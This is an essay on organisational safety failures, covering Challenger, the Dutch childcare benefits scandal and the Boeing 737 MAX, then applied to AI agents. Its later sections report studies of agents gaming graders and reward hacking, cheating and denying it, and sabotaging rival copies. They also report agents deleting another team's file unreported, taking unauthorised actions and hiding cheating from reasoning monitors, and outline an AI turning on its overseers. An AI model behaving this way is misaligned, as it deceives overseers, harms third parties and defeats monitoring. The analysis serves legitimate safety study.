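On 28 January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching at temperatures below the rockets' design range. Pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

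The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. People notice a departure from what they expected, accept it because it does no immediate harm, and then treat it as normal. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, so engineers and managers came to see some damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed their organisation's rules, which made the process hard for insiders to notice.

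A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. Even if every mission had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)^24, or about 38%.

The invented benefits office could drift in the same way. Suppose caseworkers cut reviews from 30 minutes to 25 in a busy week. Appeals take weeks to come back, so nothing seems to go wrong, and in the next busy week they cut reviews again, starting from 25 minutes.

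### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues treat this drift as one part of a wider pattern. They studied accounts of past disasters and drew from them six lessons that they think organisations keep failing to learn:

- Poor risk perception: the organisation underestimates a danger, often because each department knows only part of it.
- Incentives: growth, profit and deadlines outweigh safety.
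- Permanent rush: when a project runs late, managers recover the time from safety margins.
- No bad news: people hide or ignore unwelcome findings.
- Safe components do not make a safe system: parts that each work correctly combine to cause harm.
- Kicking the can: designers and managers pass responsibility to operators or users, who then take the blame.

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of suppressed bad news. A test by its risk department showed that rising interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

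The bank had a risk department and ran the test. Kroll and colleagues warn that audits, documentation and official critics can all become rituals that look like safety work. They cite experiments in which a person told to play devil's advocate had little effect on a group, because the others knew the dissent was insincere. A practical way to tell a safeguard from a ritual is to ask whether a bad result would change anyone's decision.

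### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, on condition that they paid part of the cost themselves. It later accused thousands of parents of fraud, mostly wrongly, and demanded the money back. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, shows how one safeguard after another failed.

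In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and also acts as the highest administrative court, recommended that the law include a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the authority had so many benefits to pay that it needed to process them mechanically. Parliament considered a clause but dropped it.

In 2009 the authority asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole allowance of a parent who had not paid the personal contribution. The lawyer favoured judging each case on its merits and saw room for a partial allowance, but called the strict reading, which allowed full cancellation, "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading and later applied it to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

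Suppose a parent received €10,000 in a year and paid €200 less than the required contribution. Under this "all or nothing" approach, the parent owed the full €10,000, not just the €200 shortfall, despite having already spent the money on childcare. If officials also alleged malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, and the parent had to repay €417 a month for two years. Allowances were largest for people on low incomes, so the poorest parents generally faced the largest demands.

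Parents could go to court, but for years the Council of State accepted the authority's reading of the law and upheld its strict approach, which the authority took as approval. When a junior finance minister wanted a gentler policy in 2012, officials cited a new ruling from the court and told him the law left no alternative. In October 2019 the Council of State ended the strict approach itself, before the government had changed the rules, so this safeguard had probably been available all along.

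In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other Dutch benefits using fake addresses. The authority responded by adding checks before payment. A model trained on past applications used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious applications for staff to examine. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, which the Dutch data protection regulator later found discriminatory. The extra checks came with €25 million of funding, which the authority had to recoup every year by cutting incorrect payments, so it had a financial reason to find errors.

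Another new team pursued childcare organisations it suspected of organised fraud. The authority stopped the allowances of all parents who used them, sometimes without warning, before investigating the parents individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong, but nobody had figures to support this. In the best-known case, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the authority still pursued the parents.

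The tax authority's director general told the inquiry that he had expected parents to be able to get mistakes corrected. But the team's weekly reports showed that caseworkers thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith. Staff handled objections slowly, and not independently of whoever had made the original decision. Humans reviewed cases at every stage, but reviewers who began by assuming guilt gave parents little protection.

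Warnings reached ministers and senior officials piecemeal. The finance ministry ran the payments and the social affairs ministry set the policy. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but social affairs officials did not support a change and neither minister pressed for one. In March 2017 a technical coordinator wrote a memo arguing that parents should be compensated, but nobody passed this advice on to the minister responsible. After the national ombudsman criticised one case that August, officials and ministers treated it as an isolated incident for almost two more years.

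The inquiry concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The third Rutte government resigned in response, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. A second inquiry reported in 2024 that officials and politicians had been "blind to people", as quoted in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The same article says that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

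The algorithm that many accounts of this scandal focus on mattered because it helped decide whom staff examined. But the strict reading dates from 2009, and the group stops came from investigations of childcare organisations. A fairer model would have spread the suspicion differently, but a missing signature would still have cost just as much.

### Counting the victims

The number of families is still in dispute. Dobbe put it at more than 26,000, and the state has since compensated 44,000 people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of those people were not victims. The state had recognised them because it had supposedly stopped their allowances without a letter giving them a chance to respond. Many did get letters, according to records that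 the politicians responsible kept from the officials assessing claims.

The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, and that it had believed the records were incomplete and chosen to trust parents. That was an understandable reaction to the original injustice. But according to NRC's sources, leaders also ignored internal warnings because they feared another accusation of unfairness, so they avoided bad news much as those behind the original policy had. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that this delayed help for the real victims.

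The budget for the recovery operation is still rising towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

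### The Boeing 737 MAX

To compete with a new fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

Two crashes followed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. In both, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) identifies many safeguards that could have prevented the crashes.

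| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Two sensors | MCAS relied on only one of them |
| An alert when the sensors disagreed | It did not work on over 80% of the aircraft; Boeing found out in August 2017 and put off the repair until 2020 |
| Pilots who could take over | The manual did not mention MCAS |
| Analysis of possible failures | Boeing did not repeat it after making MCAS more powerful in 2016 |
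| Approval by the chief project engineer | He did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| Boeing employees authorised to act for the regulator | Some knew of the dangers, and the committee found no sign that they told the regulator |
| The regulator's own experts | Those who let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual did not know about the redesign |

The pilots were the last safeguard, and Boeing had evidence that they might not be enough. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the system and called the result "catastrophic". The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond in four seconds. The day before the Indonesian crash, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit of the same aircraft worked out how to switch the system off.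 The captain left that step out of the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

Boeing had a strong reason to say little about MCAS. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the new one without simulator training. It had agreed in its contract with Southwest Airlines to a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training, and the employees present planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

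The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency's interests. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents felt "undue pressure". Insurance Journal (2019) reports that an international panel of regulators found the FAA had assigned too few specialists, who knew too little about MCAS. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), the panel also found that Boeing's certification documents never presented the system as one complete function. An FAA expert could therefore have read part of the paperwork carefully and still missed the danger.

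The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to excuse. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA's head of aviation safety later told the committee that he was not familiar with the estimate's details.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its tone is prosecutorial. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee partly agrees. It says that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule, and concludes that the rules were inadequate. There were faults elsewhere too. A repair company had rebuilt the sensor on the Indonesian aircraft, and the FAA later revoked that company's certificate over its record-keeping. But sensors sometimes fail, and a passenger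 jet should be able to survive the failure of one.

### Testing the six lessons

All six lessons fit both the Boeing and Dutch cases reasonably well, although Kroll and colleagues use Boeing mainly as an example of bad incentives.

| Lesson | Dutch tax authority | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Ministers saw separate incidents | No new failure analysis after the redesign |
| Incentives | €25 million to recoup each year | The Southwest discount |
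| Permanent rush | Benefits launched without an adequate computer system | A countdown clock in the managers' conference room |
| No bad news | The 2017 memo stopped below the minister | The ten-second test did not reach the FAA |
| Safe components, unsafe system | Court and authority each relied on the other | MCAS responded as designed to a false reading |
| Kicking the can | Parents paid for errors made by others | Pilots had to rescue a system they had not heard of |

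A list that fits this well is useful for asking questions but poor at predicting disasters. Its categories are broad, and anyone who knows how a story ends can find something for each of them. The fifth row also fits loosely, because the tax authority broke the law by stopping payments to whole groups and Boeing's sensor alert did not work. Kroll and colleagues say that these conditions are widespread in the technology industry. If so, many organisations must have them without having suffered a disaster so far. A fair test would be to score a range of organisations against the list now and compare their records in ten years.

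The list also barely covers safeguards outside the organisation. The Dutch courts, which had no sales target or launch date, failed because they deferred to the body they were supposed to check. The FAA did the same when its managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

### AI developers as organisations

People who use an AI model depend on the company that made it, much as passengers depend on Boeing. Kroll and colleagues see all six problems in AI development. They say developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, reward staff for releases, give safety reviewers no veto, justify haste by saying they are in a race, sideline research on harms, and leave users to catch mistakes.

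Their specific evidence is more limited than this suggests. They mention that Meta's chief operating officer named a conference room "Only Good News", and that Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Both examples concern social media, and neither shows how a typical AI developer decided on a release in 2026. The congressional committee had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Outsiders who judge an AI developer usually have far less, so they should be less confident in their conclusions.

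The Boeing case does suggest what to ask:

- If a model changes late in development, who repeats the safety tests?
- Does the person who approves a release know the worst test result, or only a summary?
- Whose pay depends on the release date? Boeing gave its chief project engineer stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.
- Can a worried employee take a finding to someone outside the company without losing their job?

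Staff can also leave. Kroll and colleagues say that leading AI experts choose employers partly by how seriously a company seems to take safety. A resignation can warn the public and embarrass the company, but it also removes a critic from the meetings where decisions are made. A delay to a training run or a release is better evidence of restraint, because the company has to give something up. But outsiders still need to know whether the company set the conditions for resuming in advance, and who could overrule them.

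Large internet companies already make such a commitment. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running, a team agrees on an "error budget". A service with a promised availability of 99.9% can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that allowance, the team delays new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but they have to explain why afterwards. Kroll and colleagues credit the success of error budgets to leaders who agreed beforehand to accept short-term losses.

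An AI developer could similarly specify, before testing begins, which results would stop a release. This would be harder to sustain because an outage costs the company money immediately and is easy to time, whereas harm from a model may fall on people outside the company and take months to measure. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside pressure is needed, for example from regulation.

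### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or observe. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow's theory implies that designers should simplify a system, add slack, or decide not to build it.

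Research on high-reliability organisations is more encouraging. It began with studies of places such as aircraft carriers, which handle dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents. The research found, as Kroll and colleagues describe, that such organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, investigate failures without looking first for someone to blame, let junior staff challenge senior ones, and have several people check the same thing.

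A second check works only if it is independent of the first. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%. If the second accepts half of the first one's decisions without looking, they will together miss 5.5%. Dutch parents who objected to a decision had a second check that depended on the first in roughly this way.

Little evidence separates the two theories. If a complex system runs safely for years, Perrow's supporters can say it has been lucky, and if a high-reliability organisation has an accident, its admirers can say it had lost its good habits. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to compare the theories in a 1993 book on accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. There had been no accidental nuclear war, but more close calls than the official safety record suggested.

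The Dutch and Boeing cases give Perrow less support. The pilots had seconds to respond once MCAS activated, but Boeing and the FAA had years to act before the first crash, then more than four months before the second. The Dutch authorities had even longer. In both cases, insiders had pointed out the main dangers. Kroll and colleagues say much the same about disasters in general, which is hard to reconcile with their use of Perrow to argue that failure is normal.

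For software, at least, Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling is often easy to follow. In 2024 a faulty update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Sending it to a few machines first would probably have exposed the fault. The benefits office could likewise try its vendor's update on a tenth of claims for a week. The update would then put about five extra honest people a day under suspicion instead of 49, and flags on those claims would rise from about 33 to 57 that week.

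## AI agents that act, adapt and influence one another

An AI agent is an AI component that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. The benefits office's model only scores claims and raises flags. An agent could read the case file, write to an employer, recalculate the payment and draft a refusal, choosing each step based on the last. Designers have to decide whether to treat an agent as equipment or as something closer to staff.

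Under the classic socio-technical methods, an AI agent would count as equipment. A coal-cutting machine has no aims, works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, changes only through wear or when someone alters it, and doesn't pick up behaviour from the machine beside it. Much of the classic analysis depends on these assumptions about equipment, though Trist and Mumford had little reason to state them.

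| Assumption about the technical part | Where the methods rely on it |
|---|---|
| It has no aims | Function allocation compares what people and machines can do, not what they are trying to achieve |
| It behaves the same when watched | A test on old claims predicts what will happen on live ones |
| It changes only when someone changes it | Testing every update is enough to catch a change in behaviour |
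| It does not learn from colleagues | An analyst can study one machine and assume the others are alike |

The flagging model satisfies all four, since even the bad update was a change the vendor made. Some AI agents satisfy none of them.

### Goals and shortcuts

An agent may reach its goal in a way that nobody intended. Reward hacking means getting a passing result by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat this way across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

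The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
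| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The models faced the same scenarios, so the gap in their rates comes largely from the models themselves. An office could not use these rates to forecast results in its own work, because they depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. The developer's name is also a poor predictor of a model's rate, as Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Goals can also bring agents into conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. Nobody told them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon began to sabotage each other's work, for instance by disabling accounts and shutting down competing programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two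 older models ended by force or never settled.

The experimenters created this conflict by giving incompatible instructions, much as managers do when they give two departments contradictory targets. Three human programmers would probably have asked their manager about it. Kroll and colleagues say that analysts should generally assume that the people in a system act in good faith and use their best judgement. That is a sensible starting point for caseworkers, but designers cannot safely assume the same of agents that respond to conflicting instructions with sabotage.

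### Behaviour under observation

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Anyone investigating what such an agent did therefore needs logs as well as the agent's own account.

In a later and more serious incident, agents took unauthorised actions online and showed signs of deception during one of the institute's evaluations, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Muncaster (2026) adds in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the targets included real people and organisations.

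If a later model attacked less often in such a test, that alone would not show that the problem had gone away, because the model might have recognised the test and behaved better for that reason.

Monitoring can change what an agent does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of a program that detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the program's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

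This weakens one of the benefits office's easiest safeguards, which is to run the same 100 old claims through the model every morning. The flagging model scores a three-year-old claim exactly as it would score a new one, but an agent could notice the dates and recognise the test. The office would have to disguise the old claims and mix them into the live queue, as it already does to test its caseworkers.

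### Change without an update

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using models whose internal settings stayed fixed. In most of the experiments, an agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which had the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agent not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. The agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer on purpose.

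When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid told single agents that the system would label a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. In teams whose instructions left this sentence out, 4 of 68 agents cheated. The model and the rule against cheating had not changed.

What an agent has already read can also affect whether it cheats. Vaid gave some agents a first problem alongside a teammate's accepted cheat, then a second problem with no cheat in view. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not clearly different from 32%. Cheating that has spread does not always persist. In an experiment with large networks of agents, none of the 3,055 agents given a second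 problem cheated on it.

A log of software versions would no longer be enough for the benefits office to explain a change in an agent's behaviour. The computer unit would also need a record of each agent's instructions, notes and past cases. Starting the agent afresh for each claim would remove most of the risk, but it would also erase anything useful the agent had learned, such as how fruit pickers are paid.

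### How cheating spreads between agents

In Vaid's team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the programs their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This difference is probably larger than the effect of seeing a cheat, because the records came from live teammates, and cheats were more likely to appear on problems where cheating was easy.

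Vaid also ran a cleaner comparison, setting the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example was enough to make cheating the usual response, except in Claude Opus 5.5. When it could see an accepted cheat, Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, which suggests that its true rate of cheating on these tasks is below about 4%. This may not hold for every Claude model or every kind of work, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

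Agents may copy a cheat because the label "accepted" works as permission, or because they learn from it a method that passes the test when honest methods fail. The evidence suggests both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But copying remained common even when the record described the cheat as penalised, which suggests that learning the method matters too.

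Vaid tested how far cheating would spread by building networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planting one persistent cheater in each network. Nothing in the record was labelled as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

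These results all concern programming problems that an agent cannot pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In a run at Google DeepMind, cheating arose without being planted. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared what they learned in a common library. They correctly solved 37 in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. The trick spread through the library and later through direct messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34.

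Evidence from outside planned experiments is more limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. It notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents prone to cheating more than it caused agents to cheat.

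### Giving agents an organisation

If agents influence one another as colleagues do, theories about organising people might help to organise agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, make this case. They count an organising principle H as constructive for a system S if it raises average performance R over a set of tasks above that of a baseline principle H₀:

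E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

They first discuss how to divide work among agents. In a group of medical agents, designers could create one agent for each specialty, which makes it easier to call on the right expertise, or one for each step of diagnosis, which makes errors easier to trace. They also warn that more agents need more coordination and monitoring. If all agents may message one another, the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten agents to 499,500 with 1,000.

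For management, Xian and colleagues borrow ideas from high-reliability organisations. They propose that some agents act as safety guards or compliance officers and criticise the work of other agents. They think designers cannot simply copy a human organisation, because agents can lose track of their roles in long exchanges and fail in ways that people do not. Their article is a position paper, so it mostly gives reasons to try these ideas, not evidence that they work.

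Anthropic's researchers tried something similar and found that it made little difference. They had groups of agents build a computer game for 12 hours. The instructions told the agents to form teams in one version, specified the kinds of team in another, and made one agent the chief executive in a third. The games were bad in all three versions. How well the agents coordinated depended much more on the model. Agents running two older models often made conflicting changes that nobody merged, while those running two newer ones avoided conflict mainly by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared code and merged most of it. By Xian and colleagues' test, neither roles nor hierarchy was clearly constructive. But a job title in a prompt is a weak form of organisation, since it did not, for example, give the chief executive sole power to approve changes.

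*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a more successful group. Anthropic had 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers. They finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort by a researcher and dozens of agents had taken 11 days, though the new team started with 47 proved results from that work.

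This structure conflicts with management theory on span of control, the number of subordinates whom one manager directs. The British management writer Lyndall Urwick put the limit at five or six where their jobs interlock. If the lead agent had divided the whole run equally among its helpers, each would have received about 1.7 minutes of attention. The structure could work because other parts of the system did most of what a supervisor does. Agents claimed tasks and logged finished work in a shared database, and each had a separate computing space. A program checked every proof, so nobody had to rely on a helper's claim that a step was correct. Another program screened each command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions.

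This fits minimal critical specification quite well. Anthropic fixed the goals, the boundaries and the checks, and left nearly everything else to the agents. A benefits office could copy the database and the separate spaces, but it has no program that can prove a refusal correct. Without one, a lead agent with as few as 20 helpers might pass their mistakes on to claimants.

### Checks by other agents

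Vaid tested one kind of compliance officer, an agent that reviewed each submission and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating submissions. It used the same model as the workers, so a model that readily cheats as a worker can still recognise cheating as a reviewer. This is encouraging for designers who want to separate the two roles.

But the reviewer did not stop the cheating from spreading. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record seems an obvious further step, but nobody in these experiments tried it.

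Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In the DeepMind run, about 24% of agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They audited the fake solutions, warned others and filed complaints, but had no tools to stop the exploit.

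### Self-regulation among copies

The whistleblowers had the information but not the authority, the reverse of the problem Mumford saw in semi-autonomous groups. A designer could give them that authority, for instance by letting any two agents suspend an acceptance until a person has looked at it. Members of a self-regulating group also need to notice each other's mistakes, which is harder to arrange because copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

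Anthropic's researchers describe such agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would act differently. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the project the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for limited capacity all began requesting it many times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

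In the benefits office, 12 of the 65 flags a day fall on seasonal workers. Suppose that each of the five caseworkers independently has a one in five chance of misunderstanding the rules on seasonal pay. On average they will mishandle 2.4 of the 12 flags a day, and there is about a two in three chance that at least one caseworker misunderstands the rules. A colleague who understands them may well notice the mistake.

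Now suppose that five copies of an agent replace the caseworkers, and that their model has the same one in five chance of the misunderstanding. The expected number of mishandled flags is still 2.4 a day. But the office now has a four in five chance of mishandling none of these flags and a one in five chance of mishandling all 12 every day, with no colleague to notice anything odd. Any copy can do any job, so the copies have perfect redundancy of functions, which protects the office from the crash of one copy but not from a flaw they all share.

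Groups can also fail to use knowledge that only one member has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favored the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. People also do badly at this task, so having every member write down what they know before anyone proposes an answer may help both kinds of group.

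Self-regulation therefore seems to carry over for disturbances that affect one agent at a time, but much less well for errors built into the model. Mixing models from different developers might help, as Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour in Vaid's tests suggests, though models trained on similar data may also share flaws. For the benefits office, a person who regularly reviews a few seasonal claims from scratch would be a more independent check than a sixth copy of the model.

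### Should safety work start with the model or the system?

System-safety researchers and AI alignment researchers draw different conclusions from such risks. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, also by Dobbe, develops the point that reliable software is not necessarily safe. A highly reliable facial recognition system can still do great harm if its users want to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots cope because they receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, nobody can call a model safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and suggests simpler models for dangerous settings.

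Kroll and colleagues similarly treat alignment, like a benchmark score, as a property of a component. They value technical work, but only as part of an analysis of the whole system. They reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions distract from how harm arises in particular systems.

Alignment researchers can answer that this underestimates what a capable agent might do to the system around it. Reviews, audits and stop buttons depend on feedback, and a capable enough agent with bad aims could keep that feedback looking normal while it worked against the people relying on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on its overseers once they can no longer stop it. If that is possible, developers have to get the model's aims right before an institution depends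 on it, since the institution may not get a chance to learn from its mistakes.

A little arithmetic locates the disagreement. Let N be the number of tasks, p the share on which an agent cheats, and m the share of cheats that reviewers miss. Then

undetected cheats = N × p × m.

Alignment researchers mostly work on p, and system designers on m. Take 1,000 tasks, the two extreme rates from Gray Swan, and a reviewer who misses 1 cheat in 172, as Vaid's did:

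| | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks | 8 | 0.05 |
| Agent that cheats on 62.8% of tasks | 628 | 3.7 |

Fewer cheats get through with the worst model and a good reviewer than with the best model and no reviewer, which supports Dobbe and Kroll. A good model and a good reviewer together are far better than either alone. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer's miss rate, m, is the same for every agent, which alignment researchers doubt. An agent that chose its cheats to get past the reviewer could push m towards 1, and the figures in the right-hand column would then approach those in the left.

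The evidence from current agents supports part of each position. In the same scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% depending on the model, and in the game experiment the choice of model mattered more than the assigned roles. System designers therefore cannot treat agents as interchangeable. But one accepted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, so a developer who tested the model alone would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a team.

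The two effects also depend on each other, since the accepted cheat influenced the OpenAI models but not Claude Opus 5.5. Socio-technical designers have long made a similar point about people and machines. Vaid recommends that developers test models in settings where agents can see one another's graded work. Neither side has much reason to object to this, and both could also agree that a benefits office should use an agent with no more access and ability than the job requires.

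Researchers remain divided over agents much more capable than today's. The AI Security Institute's evaluation suggests that agents may attack outsiders without permission. But it is weak evidence about whether an agent could defeat a well-run institution, because outsiders who do not expect an attack are easier targets. Kroll and colleagues go too far in ruling the question out, because an agent's aims can be one of the causes that a system analysis has to consider. STPA can already cover those aims, since analysts using it consider what happens if a controller disobeys. To judge how likely disobedience is, they would need evidence about the model that alignment researchers cannot yet reliably provide.
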